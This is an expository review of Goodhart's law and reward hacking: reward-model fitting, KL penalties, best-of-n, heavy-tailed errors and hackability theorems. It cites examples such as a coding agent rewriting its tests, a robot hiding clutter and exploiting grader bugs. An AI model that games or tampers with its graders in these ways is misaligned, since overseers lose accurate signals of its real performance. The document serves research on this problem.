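# Optimisation against learned scoring models and their measured features

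## What a learned score is and how it can be exploited

A learned scoring model is a statistical model that assigns a number or verdict to something, such as an essay, a loan application or a chatbot's answer, using a rule learned from past judgments or outcomes. Lenders, schools and employers use such models to assess people. AI companies use them to assess AI systems, and also use the scores to guide training. In each case the score is a substitute for something harder to measure, and the person or system being assessed may find ways to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while making that worse.

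Suppose a school board has 10,000 essays graded by teachers and wants a program to grade the next 10,000. The program extracts properties of each essay, such as word count, spelling errors and rarity of vocabulary. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the teachers' grades, for example half a grade point for every 100 words. The finished program is a *scorer*, which is anything that turns a performance into a number or verdict. The *target* is what the board wants the scorer to track, here writing skill. Word count is a *measured feature*, a property of the performance that affects the score, whether or not it affects the target.

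The weight on length reflects a real pattern in the teachers' pile, where longer essays did earn better grades, probably because students with more to say wrote more. The prediction will hold up as long as next year's students write the way last year's did. But if a student hears about the weight and adds 400 words of repetition, the score rises by two points, though a teacher would have marked the essay down. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents an economic model of this sequence, in which the training data are clean and people later manipulate the features at a known cost. In that model, common regression methods that shrink their weights to avoid overfitting give biased predictions after the manipulation. Training on another 10,000 of the old essays would not help the school board much, because nobody had a reason to pad them.

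### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A *reward model* is a learned scoring model whose output developers use to train or select an AI system's behaviour. For language models, the training data is usually a set of comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Annotators who disagree about what a 7 out of 10 means can often agree on which answer is better.

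In the standard recipe, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey of the field, developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the annotator chose, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the reward model's score. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so a single score, such as 4.2, means nothing by itself. If the gap is zero, either answer is equally likely to be chosen. The higher-scored answer is chosen 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with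 one that outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which formally means minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the comparisons.

The formula converts rates of agreement among annotators into differences in reward. Suppose that annotators pick the longer of two otherwise equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces this rate is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so the longer answer gets a bonus of 0.41. This bonus is small and accurately reflects the annotators' choices. How much harm it does depends on how the developers use the score.

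### Pushing on the score

The *policy* is the AI system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

The simplest way to use the reward model leaves the policy alone. In *best-of-n*, the developers draw n answers to the same prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It samples answers, scores them, adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats the cycle many times over. With nothing to hold it back, this can carry the policy a long way from the kind of text on which anyone fitted the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance, and the quantity that training maximises becomes, in the form that Wang and colleagues give,

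$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is its *KL divergence* from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before this training. This is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes this penalty as the main tool practitioners have against optimising too hard.

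The optimal solution to this trade-off multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, the length bonus raises the odds of the longer answer against an equally good shorter one by a factor of 1.5, which reproduces the annotators' 60 to 40 preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a slight preference in the data becomes close to a rule in the policy. Real training runs do not land exactly on this solution, and real answers that differ in length also differ in other ways, so the 58 is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. But it does show why the analysis needs to consider *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard behaviour is selected or trained for a high score, as well as the scorer's flaws.

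Best-of-n optimises against the score more gently. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Raising this bound by one takes nearly three times as many samples. The method can also only return answers that the original policy could have written.

A reward model is one kind of *grader*, the general word for whatever assigns the score in AI training or testing. A grader can also be another language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests on code or checks the answer to a sum. Wang and colleagues argue that all of these leave out part of what developers want. A program that checks only the final answer, for example, gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up working.

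### Gaming, hacking and tampering

A student can also earn the two extra points by learning to develop an argument, which takes more words. The measured feature and the score then rise by as much as they do for the student who pads. Raising the score by raising the target is *improvement*, and raising it without raising the target is *gaming*. Because the score is the same in both cases, one needs a second measurement of the target that the student was not working towards to tell which has happened. Much of the research on this subject depends on whether and how its designers obtained such a measurement.

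In AI research, *reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, gives the example of a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter. Its designer wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the robot could earn its reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Researchers use the term loosely, and Wang and colleagues list several near-synonyms, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation.

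*Overoptimisation*, the last of these, has a narrower meaning here. It is the range in which the score keeps rising while the target falls. One can detect it by comparing the two curves, without knowing how the policy earns its reward. According to Lambert, training on the score usually improves the true objective at first and then makes it worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones at the same task. An overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Lambert concludes that the problem is one of measurement, not generalisation. That is right about the policy, but less obviously so about the reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation drives the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its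 scores become inaccurate, and this is a failure to generalise. The length bonus is a different case, because the annotators' choices already contained it.

A policy is *reward-seeking* if it conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a policy writes at length when the evidence suggests that the grader rewards length, and briefly when the evidence suggests that it rewards brevity. A policy may instead be long-winded simply because long answers scored well in training, in which case it will be long-winded with everyone. The two policies can produce identical text on any single occasion, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing what the policy is told about the grader and keeping the task the same. People who know that an algorithm is scoring them are normally reward-seeking in this sense, which is one reason to be careful about applying results about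 people to AI systems.

The exploits described so far work through the performance being scored and leave the scorer intact. *Tampering* means interfering with the scoring equipment, including its code, its records or what reaches it. The robot that hides mugs under the table is exploiting its score, but it would be tampering if it painted over the camera that counts them. A student would be tampering by breaking into the database and changing a grade. In AI systems, the plainest case is a coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its code. Wang and colleagues place this at the far end of a four-level scheme that begins with padding and flattery. Some cases in between are harder to classify, such as an answer that persuades an AI judge to give it a high mark. Their survey hypothesises that systems move up the levels as they become more capable, but a table of examples cannot show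 that a system which starts by padding will go on to rewrite tests. The practical difference is clearer, because access controls can stop tampering but do not stop an essay scorer from rewarding padding.

### Scorers that no one fitted to data

Many scorers do not use machine learning. Figure skating has a *points table*, written and published by officials, that gives a value for each jump. In taekwondo, a *sensor* in the body protector registers a blow and compares its force with a threshold. A baseball umpire who calls a strike by eye is a *human judge*. Actual contests mix these methods. Skating, for example, adds judges' marks for quality to the values in its table.

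Only a *fitted model* is learned in the machine-learning sense, meaning that a procedure sets its parameters so that it reproduces a set of examples. Judges also learn, but through instruction, practice and correction from colleagues. A judge can notice during a competition that competitors have found an easy way to impress and start marking it down, whereas a fitted model can't do this until someone refits it. Among AI graders, a reward model is a fitted model. A language model acting as judge is also learned, though mostly from general text and often without any grades for the task at hand. A program that runs tests is more like the points table.

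A fitted model can pick up a feature that nobody chose, as the essay scorer picked up length. In sport, a committee chooses every item in a points table, and problems arise when it gives an item the wrong number of points or leaves something out. A rule change in skating can therefore show how competitors respond once a feature has a known point value, but it is very little help in explaining how a bad feature gets into a reward model.

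### The origin of Goodhart's law

The whole problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from British monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and experience with it was "troublesome and at times unhappy", according to *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The economist Charles Goodhart first presented that paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the next year, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law.

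*Goodhart's law* (2018), a later first-person account, describes how the law arose. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted an intermediate target they could steer to help control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This prompted Goodhart's remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control. He meant it as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

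Chance can also explain at least part of this observation. If a bank picks whichever of several measures has the best record to date, some of that record is luck, and the chosen measure's performance will tend to drop the most afterwards even if nobody reacts to the policy. Goodhart's account does not separate this effect from a change in behaviour. Later work does, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name.

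They also note that a similar law by the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably came first. Writing about the evaluation of social programmes in the mid-1970s, Campbell claimed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, which is close to the essay scorer, contractors in Texarkana who taught disadvantaged children were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost that value once the scores became the goal.

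The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later still. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, although Lambert and others credit it to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, whom Strathern was paraphrasing. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which tells an employer less about a graduate the more everyone expects to get one. The slogan is broader than Goodhart's claim and much more absolute, since Goodhart said only that regularities tended to collapse, while Strathern's wording allows no exception for the student who responds to the incentive by learning to write.

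Campbell admitted that the evidence for the two claims was mostly anecdotal, and Goodhart had data from only a few countries over a few years. Researchers now have much more evidence, and different kinds of it answer different questions. Mathematical and economic theory can prove that the target must fall, or need not, under stated assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a real scorer meets them. In a controlled experiment on a reward model, researchers can establish causes by changing one thing at a time, but their "true" score is often just a second model. Reports from the training and use of actual AI systems prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but rarely show how often it happens or which part of the training produced it. Field studies of people involve real stakes but seldom have a clean measure of the target, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score was gaming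 or improvement. A rule change in sport has a known date and public results before and after it, so the competitors' response is unusually easy to see, provided that nothing else changed in the same season.

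## Mathematical results on selecting by an imperfect score

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by what separates the score from the target. In the *regressional* case, the score is the target plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts on height alone ends up with some tall players who can't play. In the *extremal* case, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, even if it is accurate on ordinary days. The *causal* case requires someone to intervene and not merely select. For example, a teacher who raises the marks in the register does not increase what students have learned. The *adversarial* case adds another party with different aims. British authorities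 in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

Real cases often mix these categories. The student who pads an essay is another party with different aims, changes length directly, and may make the essay longer than any in the teachers' pile. The taxonomy therefore works better as a checklist than as a way of sorting cases. It also gives no magnitudes, which require a model of the error.

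### The best of 100

Suppose a scorer's only fault is random error. Each answer has a target value $V$ and an error $X$, which are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is $U = V + X$. A selector draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because they add two independent sources of variation, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. To find how much of this is target, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

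$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (u - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The variances here are equal, so the target accounts for half the winner's score, or 1.77. Choosing by the target itself would give 2.51 from the same 100 answers. The noise therefore lowers the result by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and anyone who treats the score as the target's value will expect twice what they get.

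*Embedded Agency* describes regressional error as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In this example, the correction halves every score. This fixes the forecast, but the same answer still scores highest and is chosen. The choice would change only if some answers had noisier scores than others.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and equals this if no two answers tie. If $q$ is the share of answers that score below a given one, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by $nq^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln q]$. For selected answers, $\ln q$ averages $-1/n$, which gives the formula. For 100 draws it comes to 3.6. The formula makes best-of-n convenient for research, but Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by their KL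 divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same result, and a policy can also change in ways that affect neither score nor target.

If the error is normal and independent of the target, the expected target is a fixed fraction of the score, so it rises whenever the score does. Stronger selection gives diminishing returns but never lowers the expected target. Gao and colleagues point out that this model cannot produce overoptimisation, which they observed when training against reward models. Real errors therefore either have a different distribution or depend on the target.

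### Rare, enormous errors

The last column of the table gives the expected target if the scorer in the example has a bug. One answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, contains a string of characters that makes the scorer add 20 points.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Expected score, no bug | Expected target, no bug | Expected target, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
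| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

The bug usually doesn't appear in a draw of 100 answers. It probably does in a draw of 1,000, and then the winner is an answer of ordinary quality that happens to contain the string. More selection has made the result worse, even though the error is still independent of quality. A draw of 10,000 contains about ten buggy answers, and selection among them begins to favour quality again.

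That small recovery depends on the bug having only one size. Errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution have no such limit. The probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$, so there is always a rarer and larger error to find. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider keeping only answers that score above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target falls back towards the average of unselected answers as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then almost always due to one extreme error, and so is almost no evidence of quality.

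A KL penalty may not prevent this. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, errors above 10,000 occur about once in a trillion answers. Suppose a new policy raises their frequency to one in 1,000 and draws the other 999 answers from the same distribution as before. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the change in probability and applies to very few answers. Making the same kind of change with even larger and rarer errors can make the gain in score arbitrarily large and the KL divergence arbitrarily small. If the target itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original cannot noticeably improve the target's average value.

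With light-tailed, independent error, the same penalty works well. In the normal example, the best policy for a given penalty strength $\beta$ raises the average target and the average error by $1/\beta$ each, so weakening the penalty improves the target without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

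The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary penalty both the score and the KL divergence would keep growing, so the target could still improve. When training holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, they expect little or no gain in the target.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail,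 they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, requires little KL divergence.

The evidence is reassuring about these two models, but it concerns the tail of the score, which only suggests what the tail of the error is like. The search also covered a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences. Graders with a fixed maximum, such as a program that returns pass or fail, cannot have heavy tails, but they can still have bugs like the one in the table. Optimisation can then favour outputs that exploit the bug if they earn full marks more easily than good work does.

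Independence is the less plausible assumption. If these reward models have light-tailed errors, and such errors rule out overoptimisation when they are independent of quality, then the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that errors depend on quality. They construct an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the mean. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers when their errors are large, and the expected target never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. The length bonus could work similarly if the answers with the most padding are also the worse ones.

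### Features that the score leaves out

Errors can depend on quality because effort spent on what the score measures is not available for anything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes and a limit on how much of them one can have together. A human values all the attributes, but the machine's objective covers only some.

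Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of these four attributes. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100.

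Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The score is 2 and the true value is 16. If the system shifts attention evenly towards what it can measure, all four attributes equal 5 at one point, where the score is 10 and the true value is 20, its maximum. The system continues past this point because the score can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, where the score and the true value are both about 14.1. The true value rises and then falls below its starting point, even though the measurement has no noise.

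Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, further gains in any attribute must eventually be worth less than what one gives up for them, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The theorem depends on the trade-off, which is realistic for recommendations because screen space is limited. It is less obviously realistic for a chatbot, which can often become more polite without becoming less accurate. The theorem also concerns optimisation that continues to the end, but developers can stop earlier or change the objective. In the same model, a human can get steady improvement by repeatedly updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes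 the world slowly enough for the human to react.

### Scores that are safe to maximise

Rather than assume a particular kind of error, one can ask whether any imperfect score would be safe no matter how a policy came to raise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score and a target *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

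$$J_{\text{score}}(\pi) < J_{\text{score}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{target}}(\pi) > J_{\text{target}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. In words, it is possible to move from one policy to another in a way that raises the score and lowers the target.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

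This second result holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It fails once the robot can act at random. For example, a policy that always cleans just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower score, 0.9, but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

A score and a target are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies contains an *open set*, this is possible only if the score and target rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. Containing an open set means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The result holds because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action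 in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result also applies to policies that already score well or are nearly deterministic, because those sets contain open sets too.

Language models choose their outputs with finely adjustable probabilities, so they come close to meeting the theorem's assumption about the policy set. The theorem's importance is limited by its strict definition of hackability. A score counts as hackable if it and the target rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem does mean that developers cannot hope to find a simplified score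 that is safe under any amount of optimisation. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, such as ten finished models, some informative score is unhackable without ranking them exactly as the target does. Nothing ensures that a fitted reward model is such a score.

### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sums to explain why the target often improves before it declines. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between the score's direction and the target's direction measures how much the two disagree.

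A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let the target be height and the score be height plus distance east, so that the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training starts in open space and moves up and east, raising both the score and the target, until it reaches a roof that slopes down to the east by half a metre per metre. The score can then increase only by moving east down the roof, where each metre east raises the score by half a point and lowers the target by the same amount.

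The score also rises more slowly after the roof, at about 0.32 of its earlier rate per metre travelled. Karwowski and colleagues turn this slowdown into a stopping rule. If the angle between score and target is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its value in open space. Beyond that point, at least one target within the permitted angle would get worse. For 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the roof. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would use a threshold of 0.26 and, since 0.32 is above it, continue training down the roof.

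They tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids with at most 14 squares a side, with randomly generated rewards. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This shows that the pattern can occur without language models or human annotators, but because the rewards were random, the figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in real training. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to prevent a fall for every target within the angle, although only one of them is real.

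To use the rule, developers need a limit on the angle, which they don't have in advance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward. Developers also need the frequency of every action in every situation, which they can only approximate in a large system.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Developers usually know only that the score agrees fairly well with good judgement on the sort of output they have looked at. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of agreement. A score is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the target over the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that score does worse on the target than the reference policy.

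One of their cases is a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The target is short commutes and the score is average speed. Higher average speed means shorter commutes when everyone drives normally. But when the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, but the drivers stuck behind the blocking cars never reached their destinations.

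This definition is much more lenient than that of Skalse and colleagues. It also differs from overoptimisation, since a target that peaks and then falls halfway back to its starting level has not yet gone below the reference policy. In exchange for the leniency, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a guarantee. Writing $\Delta$ for the improvement over the reference policy and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation under it,

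$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{target}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{score}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It averages the ratio of new to old probabilities over the new policy's outputs, then subtracts one. Because it uses the ratio rather than its logarithm, it is far more sensitive to rare outputs that have become much more common. The heavy-tail exploit with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

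The correlation in the best-of-n example is 0.71. For the best of 4 answers, the guaranteed improvement in the target is 0.32, and the actual improvement is 0.73. From 13 answers on, the guaranteed figure is negative, although the target keeps rising. The guaranteed figure becomes negative so early because the guarantee must hold for every kind of error with the same correlation, including bugs.

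Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in five settings, including the traffic simulator and a language model for which a larger reward model served as the target. In all five, training on the score without a penalty left the target below the reference policy's level. For the language model, the target value was 16.37 under the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and slightly higher, 16.94, with a chi-squared penalty. Both of these results use the best penalty strength, which a developer who cannot see the target would have to guess.

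The assumption about correlation is the easiest in this section to check, because it requires only a sample of ordinary outputs and a trustworthy judgement of each. It is also plausible for a reward model fitted to outputs from the reference policy. But a correlation with annotators' choices is not enough to confirm it if the annotators share the reward model's bias, as they did with length.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

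In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues try to explain these failures with one hypothesis, the *proxy compression hypothesis*. Human goals have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a grader compresses them into a single score or verdict. Different behaviours then receive the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one both get full marks. Strong optimisation pushes the policy into these blind spots, and if the grader and the policy adapt to each other during training, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable.

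This is a hypothesis, not a theorem. It gives no measure of compression, so it doesn't predict how much hacking a given amount of compression leads to. Compression into one number can't be the fault by itself, because Wang and colleagues also write the true objective as one number. The problem depends on which distinctions the compression removes. Equal scores also create no pressure towards the fabricated proof, because under the optimal KL-penalised policy, two answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had before training. Something else must favour the fabrication, and Wang and colleagues propose that it takes less effort to produce. That may often be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

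A good test would vary compression and hold ordinary accuracy constant. Researchers could build several graders that agree with experts equally often on fresh answers. Some would judge only the final result, and others would also check the working, the sources and the tone. Researchers would then train the same policy against each grader with the same optimisation pressure, and have experts not involved in the training judge the results. The hypothesis predicts that the target falls sooner under the more compressed graders. If graders of equal accuracy fail equally, the idea of compression explains nothing beyond what the older idea of error already explains.

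To test the claim about mutual adaptation, researchers would instead need to compare a fixed grader with one they keep refitting on the policy's latest outputs, using new expert labels. If refitting reliably removes the blind spots, this part of the hypothesis is wrong. One result already counts against a simple version of the claim about capability. When Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same reward model, the larger policy did not overoptimise more.

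## Economic models of people who respond to a score

The theorems about selection show what harm an error in the score can do, but they mostly ignore the effort that optimising takes. People stop trying to raise their score when the reward is no longer worth the effort. Economic models assume that each person weighs the two, and use this assumption to predict how people will direct their effort.

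### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Standard economic models of the time could not represent the opponents' worry because the worker in them had only one task.

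In the new model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per point on the test. Teachers do some of both kinds of teaching even without a bonus. The best bonus is then

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

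$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on tested and untested teaching. The $C$ terms describe how the cost of extra effort on one task changes as the teacher does more of that task or the other. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching. The formula's denominator grows with the noise in the test, $\sigma^2$, and the teacher's dislike of risk, $r$, because noise makes the bonus risky.

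Suppose the test has no noise, so the denominator is 1, and both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the school gains 0.5 on net, so the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero, and the school should pay a flat salary even though its test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1.

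Flat pay is also best in a starker case, where a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can switch effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. This result depends on the extreme assumption that effort is perfectly interchangeable. Another solution is to split the job, giving strong incentives to the person who does the measurable tasks and flat pay to the person who does the rest.

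Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents on commission. This finding fits the theory, but it is a correlation. Economists later tested the prediction about teachers in an experiment in Kenya.

### A game in two moves

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two moves. The scorer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each profile. Each person then sees the rule and may change their profile at a cost. The scorer wants to accept exactly the people who deserved it on their original profiles, so every change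 counts as gaming in the model.

Because the scorer moves first and knows the costs, it can set a threshold that allows for how people will respond. Suppose that children from homes with at least 50 books deserve a place, and that parents will buy up to 20 books to get one. The school should require 70 books. Families with at least 50 will then buy any they need to reach 70, families with fewer won't, and the school will admit only the deserving children and all of them. However, deserving families with fewer than 70 books will have to buy more for no educational reason.

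Hardt and colleagues prove that a similar approach works whenever costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each profile has a number attached, and the cost of moving to a profile with a higher number is the difference between the two. The scorer then only needs to find the right cut-off for that number, which takes little computation. The resulting rule is close to the best that any rule can do against gaming, but even the best rule may do poorly if the number has little to do with merit.

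With more general costs, each profile that the scorer accepts lets in everyone who can reach it at low enough cost, whether they deserve it or not, so the scorer has to choose all the accepted profiles together. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best combination is NP-hard, even if the scorer already knows who deserves acceptance. No efficient method can therefore do this in every case unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result and doesn't rule out finding a reasonably good rule.

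They also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features, making it ten times as costly for a spammer to remove links as to add words. Their rule beat a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming, even when the costs it assumed were somewhat wrong. But they calculated the gaming from a cost function and did not test the rule on actual spammers.

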